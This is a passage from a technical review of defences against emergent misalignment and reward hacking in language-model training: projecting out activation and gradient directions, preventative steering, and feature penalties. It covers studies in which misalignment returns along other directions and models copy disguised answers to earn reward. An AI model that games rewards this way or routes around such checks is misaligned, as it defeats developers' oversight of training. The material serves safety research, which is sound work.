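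Activation projection can also miss information, because it removes only what lies along the chosen directions. Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) indicate a trait, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) indicate its absence. Both groups average to zero, so the difference between their averages gives no direction to remove. But multiplying the two entries still separates the groups, giving 1 when the trait is present and −1 when it is absent. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in image models, where products of activations still carried information about a concept after projection.

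Softer constraints can fail as well. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised movement along a trait direction and found that the model came to represent the trait along other directions. In BLOCK-EM, a penalty on misalignment features also lost its effect under further training.

### Steering towards the trait, or away from it

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training, instead of removing it, and stops adding it afterwards. The direction, called a persona vector, is a steering vector built from prompts with instructions to show the unwanted trait and prompts with instructions to avoid it.

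A one-number example shows why this can work. Let $z$ be the amount of the trait that the weights supply, $\alpha$ the amount that steering adds, and $t$ the amount that best fits the training data. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 (z + \alpha - t)^2$$

Training settles at $z = t - \alpha$, where $z$ is the amount the weights supply along the direction, $t$ is the amount that best fits the data, and $\alpha$ is the amount steering adds. Suppose $t$ is 5. Without steering, the weights learn to supply 5 units. If steering adds 5 units, the weights learn to supply none, and the trait is absent when steering stops. If steering subtracts 3 units, the weights learn to supply 8. With projection, later layers receive zero along the direction whatever the weights supply. The gradient with respect to $z$ is then zero, so training does not push $z$ either way, but the loss stays high unless the model can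 fit the data another way.

The measured gradients are consistent with this explanation. In tests with an "evil" persona vector, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that the training data normally pushed activations towards the trait, and that preventative steering reversed the push.

Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering prevented emergent misalignment very well in supervised training and kept answers coherent. But it also weakened the narrow behaviour, and in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task.

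In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested two milder traits, sycophancy and hallucination, on three models. Measured expression of each trait rose to 89–100% after plain training on data that showed it. The strongest preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 28–76%, but hallucination only to 70–95%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed.

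Steering also affected refusals, which general ability tests don't measure. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than it made to hallucination itself. Part of this drop may come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from one run, so a change this small could be noise.

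Drake and Eberstadt also steered the other way. They trained all 7 billion weights of a Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting the model's misalignment direction from its activations. In their first run, misaligned answers rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at moderate strength and 51.2% at high strength. Over three runs, the average rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. They suggest that training overcompensates for the subtraction, as in the one-number example.

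These are the main results from the two studies. The studies used different questions and judges, so rates are comparable only within a row.

| Change during training | Model and data | Without it | With it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations (Nadaf) | 14B, financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project out of weight gradient (Nadaf) | 14B, financial advice | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not run |
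| Project out of activations (Drake and Eberstadt) | 32B, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Subtract from activations (Drake and Eberstadt) | 7B, medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when it is open, as in bad medical advice. Nadaf's results count against that rule, because projection prevented misalignment from risky financial advice, which is openly harmful. He argues that the outcome depends on the operation, since subtraction drives the trait's value below zero while projection only sets it to zero.

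Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt's own finding that projection reduced the misalignment caused by medical advice from 21.4% to 9.8%. But Drake and Eberstadt applied that projection to a finished 32-billion-weight model as it generated answers, so the result is weak evidence about what projection does during training. Nadaf's runs trained adapters, whereas the subtraction experiment trained all the weights. Neither study projected the direction out of activations while training all the weights on medical advice, which would be the most direct test of the two explanations.

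## How long does a projection hold under continued training?

Gradient projection filters weight updates but leaves the reward for the unwanted behaviour in place, so training keeps pushing towards that behaviour through the updates the projection still allows. A projection that looks successful after a short run may only have delayed the behaviour.

### A worked example of delayed return

Suppose a model has three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its reward is

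$$R = c + \left(a + \tfrac12 b^2\right)$$

where $c$ is honest skill and the bracket is the hack. Training starts at $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$ and climbs the reward with a step size of 0.1. The reward's slope is 1 along $a$ and $c$, and $b$ along $b$. Each ordinary step therefore adds 0.1 to $a$ and to $c$, and multiplies $b$ by 1.1. The hack reaches 1 in 10 steps, almost entirely through $a$.

A developer who examined the hack at the start would block $a$, which accounts for 99.99% of the squared length of the hack's gradient, (1, 0.01). With $a$ blocked, $b$ still grows by 10% a step. The hack is worth 0.007 after 26 steps, so anyone who stopped the experiment then would conclude that the projection had worked. But the hack's value rises to 0.10 by step 40 and reaches 1 at step 52.

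Starting $b$ ten times smaller delays its growth by only 25 steps, because the growth is exponential. In reinforcement learning, a trick that a model rarely tries can grow in the same way. The policy gradient reinforces the trick in proportion to how often the model samples it, so the model's use of it increases slowly at first and then quickly.

Blocking the full starting gradient, (1, 0.01), would keep the hack from changing in this noiseless example. But real training is noisy, and with that direction blocked, any disturbance to $b$ would grow by 10% a step.

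The developer can hold the hack at 0.00005 by recomputing its gradient, (1, $b$), at every step and projecting it out of the update. Only $c$ then changes, so honest skill still grows. This works because the example gives a formula for the hack. In a real training environment, the developer would need a way to measure hacking as the model changes, and could then subtract the measured hacking from the reward instead.

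Gradient projection changes how training optimises the loss, but the loss and its minima stay the same, as *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out. If hacking gets more reward than honest work, it still does after the projection. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that projection delayed hacking in experiments. Ordinary training led to hacking within about 50 steps, while runs with projection went at least 200 steps without it.

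A projection can sometimes hold through long training. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) blocks updates along the leading 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, the input and output patterns to which the matrix responds most strongly. With this projection, Qwen3-8B's average on five general benchmarks fell only from 81.0% to 80.1% after five passes through a set of science problems, compared with 47.1% after plain fine-tuning. The model also learned the science task better, scoring 85.4% with the projection and 76.1% without it. But nothing in the science data rewarded the model for losing its general abilities, so the result is good evidence that projection can prevent a side effect for a long time and much weaker evidence that it can block something the training rewards.

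### When stored directions go out of date

Farajtabar and colleagues justify using old gradients in orthogonal gradient descent by pointing out that large networks have many good solutions, so weights that suit both tasks should lie close to the old weights, where the stored gradients are still roughly right. This argument weakens as training moves the weights further from the old ones. Bennani and colleagues proved an exact guarantee, but it does not cover this case because it assumes that output gradients never change.

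The error depends on how far the weights move, so a smaller learning rate helps less over many steps than over one. In the earlier example, where an old output included the square of the second weight, a learning rate ten times smaller cut the error after one step from 0.16 to 0.0016. But if the gradient stays the same, ten of these smaller steps move that weight as far as the large one, and the error is again 0.16.

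Farajtabar and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate below 0.001 brought no further benefit, so the forgetting that remained at that rate must have had another cause, such as outdated gradients or old examples missing from the store.

Directions can become outdated quickly during fine-tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that gradients may change rapidly when the fine-tuning dataset is small or unlike the earlier data. The developer can recompute the directions in response, but the effect depends on what they use to compute them.

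Sun and colleagues' method, which protects general abilities during safety training, recomputes its protected directions from a fixed set of reference examples, so it aims to protect the same abilities as the weights change. Chavan and colleagues instead recompute the leading directions of the current weights, which changes what is protected each time. A direction that the original model relied on can gradually lose its protection.

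The table averages their results over four tasks on Qwen3-8B. The original model scored 81.0% on general ability.

| Refresh | Accuracy on the new task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Every 100 steps | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

Frequent refreshing improved learning but weakened protection of the original model. If the model has already begun to misbehave, this kind of refresh also adds a risk that the new directions may protect the misbehaviour too.

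Refreshing the projection from reference examples avoids some of that risk but doesn't undo earlier damage. If a model's refusals have weakened by the time the developer recomputes their gradients, an output-preserving projection will keep them at the weakened level.

Recomputing the projection direction at every step still gives only a first-order guarantee. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) studies OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that lies along the current weights. To first order, this should keep the length of the weight vector fixed. But on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, OrthoGrad produced longer weights at the end of training. One possible reason is that a step perpendicular to the weight vector always lengthens it. For example, a perpendicular step of length 1 from (3, 4) increases the length from 5 to about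 5.1.

### What the optimiser does after the projection

Some optimisers can move the weights along a direction that the projection has removed from the gradient. Momentum alone does not, because it replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, and if all of those are perpendicular to a protected direction, their average is too.

Projecting each gradient keeps the weights from moving along the protected directions only while those directions stay fixed. If the projection starts to block a direction along which the weights have been moving steadily, the optimizer's running average still contains gradients from before the change. An average that keeps 90% of its value at each step will move the weights a further nine ordinary steps' worth along the newly blocked direction as it decays. Resetting or projecting the average each time the protected directions change prevents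 this.

Memory-saving optimisers, which store their averages inside a small subspace, have a related problem. *FRUGAL* (2024) points out that when one such method, GaLore, changes subspace, its old averages and new gradients lie in different subspaces. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) gives the correction, which can use a linear map to carry over the average gradient but needs a different formula for the average of squared gradients.

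Adam uses both averages. With $\tilde g$ as the projected gradient and typical settings, it computes for each weight separately

$$
\begin{aligned}
m &\leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,\tilde g \\
s &\leftarrow 0.999\,s + 0.001\,\tilde g^2 \\
\Delta w &= -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The formula leaves out a correction for the first steps.) The division gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps, and this can tilt the update back into the protected subspace. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). Their inner product is zero. If the second weight's gradients have recently been twice as large as the first's, Adam rescales the update to (1, −0.5), whose inner product with (1, 1) is 0.5.

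Chavan and colleagues measured this leak in a small test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps on eight easy completions, such as naming the capital of France, and recorded how much of the weight change fell in protected directions. They also measured how much the model's loss rose on four unrelated sentences.

| What they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
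|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient helped, but most of the weight change still fell in the protected space. The 69% would not necessarily apply to a projection that blocks a few directions linked to misbehaviour, because this test protected almost the whole space and left Adam very little room outside it. The ranking of the methods is more informative. Projecting both the gradient and the step did worse than projecting the step alone, although both kept the update entirely out of the protected space. Chavan and colleagues explain that Adam sets its step sizes from the gradients it receives, so using only the small projected gradients produces steps of the wrong scale.

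Adam can also cancel the effect of a projection that removes only part of the gradient along a protected direction. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 4 at every step. Adam divides the gradient by its usual size, which is also 4, and gets 1. If a projection halves the gradient to 2, the usual size soon falls to 2 as well, so Adam gets 1 again and the weight moves as fast as before.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, analyse this effect. If the projection removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient along a direction, Adam's scaling in that direction grows by a factor of about

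$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Apart from $\epsilon$, the result is exact only if the direction is a single weight. In a language model with 256 million weights and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the measured factor was 2.14, close to the predicted 2.

They then trained the model on eight kinds of text in turn. On their measure of forgetting, where lower is better, plain training scored 12.6 and projecting the gradient before Adam scored 11.0. Using the projected gradient for Adam's first average but the original gradient for its second lowered the score to 9.1.

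On a harder sequence, whose tasks shared more directions, the same correction raised the score from 13.2 under plain training to 14.1, where lower is better. Hu and colleagues reduced it to 9.4 by weakening the projection whenever a large share of the gradient lay in the protected subspace. That rule suits tasks that share useful directions, but it would be a poor choice for blocking a reward hack, because it would weaken the protection when the gradient pointed most strongly towards the hack.

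*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning agents trained on three games in sequence forgot the earlier ones when Adam received projected gradients. Projecting Adam's output instead prevented the forgetting.

Weight decay is another source of leakage. AdamW, the version of Adam that *Subspace Networks* (2025) adapts for training within a subspace, subtracts a small fraction $\lambda$ of the weights themselves at each step:

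$$w \leftarrow w + \Delta w - \lambda w$$

The last term does not come from the gradient, so projecting the gradient does not change it. If $\lambda$ is 0.00001, then 10,000 steps shrink the weights along a blocked direction by about 10%. This shrinkage matters most when a developer trains all the weights. With an adapter, decay usually acts only on the new weights and pulls the model back towards its original state.

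Chavan and colleagues' algorithm avoids both kinds of leak by projecting the whole difference between the weights before and after the optimiser's step. But even perfect confinement would not have helped the developer in the worked example, where $a$ never changed.

### Misalignment that came back

The best-studied case of a blocked behaviour returning involves a penalty instead of a projection. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to stop emergent misalignment by penalising changes in selected features, which a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations.

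They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They compared the misaligned model with the original at layer 20 of 32 and picked out the 250 features whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most. Steering then showed which of these affected behaviour. A useful feature had to cause misalignment when they pushed it in the original model, and to reduce misalignment when they pushed it the other way in the misaligned one. They kept 20 features and trained the original model again with the loss

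$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The average runs over the tokens of the training answers. $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

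After one pass through the financial data, 40% of the ordinary model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at a strength of 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, but at the higher strength 12% of answers were incoherent. Across six domains of bad data, penalising the same features at a strength of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. Because the narrow task was to give bad advice, this experiment tested whether misbehaviour could be contained, as did Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment.

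When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training for more passes through the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not come back. The model had become misaligned without them, much as the hack in the worked example grew through $b$ while $a$ stayed at zero.

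Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true. The features may have changed meaning as the model changed, so that suppressing them no longer suppressed misalignment. The model may have come to produce misalignment through other directions at layer 20 that the penalty did not cover. Or layers 21 to 32, which come after the penalty, may have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked harmless.

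They think the first is unlikely, partly because earlier research found that such features often keep their function when a base model becomes an assistant. They also checked that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately after longer training. This is fairly weak evidence, since a feature can help reconstruct an activation even if later layers now use it differently.

To test the third explanation, they froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned. This means it can return without changes to the later layers, although such changes might still contribute when those layers are not frozen.

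Activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those of another model and leaves the weights unchanged, gave more evidence on the location. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first replaced the activations on the prompt with those of the original model, one layer at a time. Misalignment fell more when they did this at early layers than at late ones. They treat this as weak evidence. The design may favour early layers, because replacing activations there also changes what every later layer computes from the prompt.

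The second patching test replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token with the original model's activation as the fine-tuned model wrote its answer. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to zero, none became incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers still had their altered weights but did not produce misalignment from the original model's activations. The cause must therefore have reached layer 20 by the time the model wrote each token. This is strong evidence against the third explanation, but it does not distinguish between the first two, which both place the cause at layer 20 or earlier.

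The last piece of evidence supports the second explanation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model that had become misaligned again, and found a new set of 20 features at layer 20 that could steer its behaviour. On a score that combines how much misalignment a feature can cause and how much it can remove, the new set averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. They then repeated the long training while penalising 100 features drawn from both searches. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original 20, but the larger set only partly fixed the problem.

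The improvement might have come from penalising more features, whatever their source. In shorter runs, penalising larger sets generally reduced misalignment, and sets of the same size gave similar results wherever their features came from. Penalising 100 features from the first search alone would have been a useful control.

### From feature penalties to projected gradients

In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a penalty on activations and did not project any gradients, so any lesson from it for gradient projection is an inference. Nadaf's results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggest that what works on activations can fail on weight gradients. We therefore cannot predict how long a projection would last from the time misalignment took to return in BLOCK-EM.

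The reason the misaligned behaviour returns probably applies to both methods. Under either one, misaligned behaviour still helps the model fit the data, and both cover only the directions that a developer has found. If other directions can produce the same behaviour, longer training gives the model more opportunity to learn them.

A developer has to test the behaviour itself, and keep testing for at least as long as the real training run will last, because monitoring the blocked directions would not reveal the behaviour's return. In BLOCK-EM, the penalty stayed near zero while about a third of the answers became misaligned. With an exact projection, movement along the blocked directions is zero by construction, so measuring it cannot show whether the behaviour has returned.

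A developer could also copy the partial repair by letting the behaviour return in a trial run, finding the directions it used the second time, and blocking those too. The new features' lower steering score might mean the alternatives weaken with each round. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran only one round, and each added direction could remove more of the useful gradient. For reward hacking, the method also requires someone to recognise the new hack when it appears.

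## Does projection stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, but most tests of projection against unwanted behaviour have used supervised training. The main direct test in reinforcement learning, by Deng and colleagues, gave an encouraging result but lacked the controls needed to tell whether projection made learning safer or just slower.

### Splitting the policy gradient

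Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a prompt. The policy gradient averages their contributions, so a developer who knew which answers were hacks could write it as two sums:

$$g = \underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hacks}} A_i\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(y_i\mid x)}_{g_{\text{hack}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{honest}} A_i\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(y_i\mid x)}_{g_{\text{honest}}}$$

Some of the honest answers are failed attempts, which have negative advantages. Training adds a small multiple of $g$ to the weights because the aim is to raise a reward rather than lower a loss.

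Projecting out the hacking part leaves

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{honest}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{honest}},\, g_{\text{hack}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{hack}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{hack}}$$

The projection removes all of $g_{\text{hack}}$, along with any part of $g_{\text{honest}}$ that lies in the same direction. The two gradients usually overlap because a hack and an honest success both have to present the answer in the right format and finish within the length limit, and reinforcing either one takes probability away from failed attempts.

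Suppose three weights control format, honest skill and the hack, in that order, with $g_{\text{hack}}$ = (1, 0, 1) and $g_{\text{honest}}$ = (1, 1, 0). The projected update is (0.5, 1, −0.5). The hack gets no more likely, because the drop in the third weight offsets the better format, but the model learns the format only half as fast as it would from the honest answers alone. If the developer can label each answer, it is better to leave the hacks out of the sum, which keeps the full honest update of (1, 1, 0).

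*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a toy problem where a flawed reward model scored some answers too highly. A penalty that corrected every answer along a single direction only partly reduced hacking and was too conservative. Weighting each answer by the reliability of its advantage preserved more of the true reward.

Hacks also weaken the training signal for honest answers, because the advantage compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight answers is an honest success and the rest fail. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the honest answer's advantage is 7/8. If six of the failures become hacks, the average reward rises to 7/8 and the honest answer's advantage falls to 1/8. If all eight answers earn the reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from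 the group. A projection that starts when most answers are already hacks can therefore keep hacking from increasing but still leave honest answers with almost no signal.

### Noisy gradients and a robotics benchmark

A policy gradient is computed from a limited sample of answers, so it can vary a lot from batch to batch, which makes it harder for any method to estimate a direction from it. If a model tries a hack once in a thousand answers and each training step uses 2,000 answers, the developer has about two examples per step to estimate the hack's gradient from.

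Noise is a particular problem for A-GEM because it projects only when two gradients have a negative inner product. Suppose the true inner product is −1 and sampling noise gives the measured value a standard deviation of 5. The measured value will be positive about 42% of the time, and in those cases A-GEM will apply the harmful update unchanged.

A-GEM failed badly in an early reinforcement learning test. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, and then on the same ten again. The average success rate at the end was 7% with A-GEM and 5% with no protection. After the robot moved on from a task, its success rate on that task fell by an average of 71 percentage points with A-GEM and 73 without. PackNet, which reserves and then freezes a share of the weights for each task, reached 80% with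 no measurable forgetting.

Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the gradients were too noisy for A-GEM's rule, but their follow-up gives this explanation little support. On the ten-task version, they tried up to 1,024 old examples per step instead of 128. This should cut the noise in the old gradient almost threefold, but no setting did significantly better than the others.

Their other explanation is that A-GEM also constrained the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the network controlling the robot. Most of the other methods protected only the controlling network. A method that replayed all the old data also constrained the critic, and it reached only 12%. A third method, which penalises changes to important weights, did well until the researchers applied it to the critic too. GRPO has no critic, so A-GEM's failure may be weak evidence about language models.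 Adam may also have contributed to the failure, since it can undo a projection applied to the gradient.

### A reward that keeps paying for the hack

A blocked hack can gradually return during reinforcement learning because each update changes the answers the model produces next, whereas the examples in supervised training stay the same.

Idealised reinforcement learning would not favour hacks over honest successes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a standard result about training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If an answer $y$ to some prompt has probability $p_0(y)$ in the original model and earns the reward $r(y)$, its probability under the best possible policy is

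$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z} p_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

A hack and an honest success earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the original model produced 40 honest successes for every hack, the trained model would too.

Real training departs from this ideal because all prompts share the same weights. Let $h$ be a wrong answer that the checker accepts on some prompts. Li and colleagues show that the part of the gradient that links $h$ across prompts changes its log-probability on prompt $x$ at the rate

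$$\frac1N\sum_{x'} \kappa_{xx'}\;\pi(h\mid x')\,\big[r(x',h) - V(x')\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $\kappa_{xx'}$ measures how strongly learning $h$ on one prompt carries over to another, and $V(x')$ is the average reward on prompt $x'$. Training on a prompt where $h$ is rewarded pushes $h$ up in proportion to $1 - V$, and training on a prompt where it is not rewarded pushes it down in proportion to $V$. If the prompts are otherwise alike, $h$ spreads when the share of prompts where it is rewarded exceeds the average reward.

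They tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 weights that multiplied single-digit numbers. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When every prompt accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all the prompts accepted the same one, the figure ended at 16%, although one extreme run out of ten raised that average a lot. At the next higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The pattern disappeared when each prompt had its own weights.

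A loophole that works on every prompt is a demanding test of projection, because no prompt pushes the model away from the hack. If a loophole works on only a few prompts, projecting out the hack's direction could do harm, because it would also remove the push away from the hack that the other prompts provide. That push might have suppressed the hack without any help. A one-sided rule that blocks only movement towards the hack would keep it. Li and colleagues did not test projection, so this is an inference from their formula.

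### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

The alternative to blocking a hack is to restrict weight updates to trusted directions. This works only if the model can learn the intended task using those directions alone, which depends on how reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted models' original weights from their weights after reinforcement learning. They split each matrix's change into patterns and ranked them by size:

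$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The vector $v_i$ represents a feature of the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the layer's output changes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the pattern. They then kept only the largest pattern in each matrix, rescaled it to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model reached about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

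This is encouraging for projection because it means a useful update can fit into very few directions. Those directions are hard to find before training, but Cai and colleagues show that they can be partly inferred from its early stages. They extrapolated the leading pattern from the first 40% of a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B and reached an average score of 49.4%, compared with 45.3% at that point without extrapolation and 51.5% after the full run. Extrapolating from the first 10% gave 43.4%.

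Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, made changes ten to a hundred times larger, and no single pattern captured most of the benefit. A developer who wants trusted directions for reinforcement learning might therefore do better to take them from a short reinforcement learning run in a clean environment than from supervised training.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give another reason for this. They looked at a model's principal weights, the entries that are largest when one keeps only the leading patterns of the original weight matrix. Supervised fine-tuning tends to change these weights, whereas reinforcement learning changes them less often than chance would predict. (This is compatible with the finding of Cai and colleagues, because the change can have one dominant pattern that lies away from the dominant patterns of the original matrix.)

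Zhu and colleagues then restricted reinforcement learning to selected weights. Training only the principal half gave the worst results of the restrictions they tried. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched ordinary training. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, was no better than plain LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates.

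A projection that protects the leading directions of the original weights, as Chavan and colleagues' does, may therefore do little to restrain reinforcement learning. That would help preserve old skills with little interference in training, but if hacks also develop away from those directions, the projection would not stop them. Zhu and colleagues did not study hacking, but they found that five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. The overlap in one block was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.5 expected by chance. If honest and hacking runs overlap in the same way, we cannot tell from an update's location whether it contributes to honest behaviour or to hacking.

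### Trusted-direction projection

Deng and colleagues first compared a clean run with a hacking run. In each, they measured the cosine similarity between the leading output direction of every matrix's change at step 20 and the leading direction at step 80. The similarity averaged around 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. They conclude that a model starts to hack when its training drifts away from a stable path. The results are also consistent with hacking causing the drift, since a model that switches from solving problems to exploiting a loophole would presumably start changing its weights in a new way.

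Their method tries to prevent the drift. It trains the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data and decomposes the resulting change in each weight matrix. The $K$ leading output directions become the columns of a matrix $U$. Reinforcement learning then replaces each matrix's gradient $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^\top G, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^K\sigma_j}$$

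Without $\Lambda$, this would be an ordinary projection that keeps only the trusted directions. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for the directions along which clean training moved furthest. Suppose $K$ = 2, the singular values are 3 and 1, and the gradient has components of 4 and 4 along the two trusted directions. The weights are then 3/4 and 1/4, so the method keeps 3 of the first component and 1 of the second, and discards the rest of the gradient.

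The loophole came from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which put the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, disguised as a problem number. A model can earn full reward by copying the number and writing plausible reasoning around it. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy when trained on these problems, and it failed when Wang and colleagues removed or replaced the number.

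Deng and colleagues used the instruction-trained version of the same model, with 24,379 training problems and 1,498 held out. They sampled eight answers per problem, kept a weak KL penalty in every run, and measured true reward on problems without the loophole. Their baselines were gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that still perform well after small changes.

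| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K$ = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K$ = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K$ = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs (passes through the training problems), every model trained without projection could no longer solve any problems without hacking, while the models trained with projection still had a true reward of 0.51 to 0.53. Under plain training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With $K$ = 1 it did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with $K$ = 5 or 10 the model went about 200 steps without hacking.

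The table may make the larger subspaces look better than they would after longer training. The stated settings imply 2,048 answers per step, or 256 problems if that figure counts every sampled answer. Two epochs would then take about 190 steps. Deng and colleagues describe the runs with $K$ = 5 and 10 as free of hacking until just after that point. Only $K$ = 1 is reported to stay free of hacking well beyond it.

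The differences between the projected runs are too small to show which $K$ is best. With 1,498 test problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013 from sampling alone, and Deng and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated each run. The gap between 0.5 and zero is far too large to be sampling error.

### Safer learning or slower learning?

Deng and colleagues describe their 2026 workshop paper as a preliminary study, and it covers one model and one loophole. The most important missing control is a random subspace of the same size. In a layer with 2,048 outputs, $K$ = 1 leaves only one of 2,048 output directions, a restriction so severe that it could delay hacking whether or not that direction is trustworthy. A subspace built from unrelated text would be an even better control, for the same reasons that apply to activation directions.

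Projection can also slow training down. If the trusted direction holds 1% of the gradient's squared length, plain gradient steps raise the reward at 1% of the ordinary rate to first order, so 400 projected steps achieve about as much as 4 ordinary ones. Since plain training took about 50 steps to hack, the run with $K$ = 1 may have avoided hacking only because the model had barely changed. Its steady true reward is consistent with this. The table does not give the untrained model's score, so we can't tell from it how much honest skill the projected runs gained.

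The weights $\alpha_i$ are a less likely cause of the delay. With $K$ = 1, the only weight is 1, so it causes no shrinkage. With $K$ = 10, the weights average 0.1, so plain gradient steps would be shorter along the leading direction than with $K$ = 1. If this shrinkage prevented hacking, hacking should have started later with $K$ = 10, but it started sooner.

The answer also depends on the optimiser, which Deng and colleagues do not name. If it was Adam, shrinking the gradient would make little difference, but Adam's rescaling would also change the direction of the step. With $K$ = 1, the projected gradient at step $t$ has the entries $u_i a_{t,j}$, where $u$ is the trusted direction and $a_t$ varies from step to step. Ignoring $\epsilon$, Adam's step for each entry is proportional to

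$$\frac{u_i\,\overline{a_j}}{\sqrt{u_i^2\;\overline{a_j^2}}} = \text{sign}(u_i)\,\frac{\overline{a_j}}{\sqrt{\overline{a_j^2}}}$$

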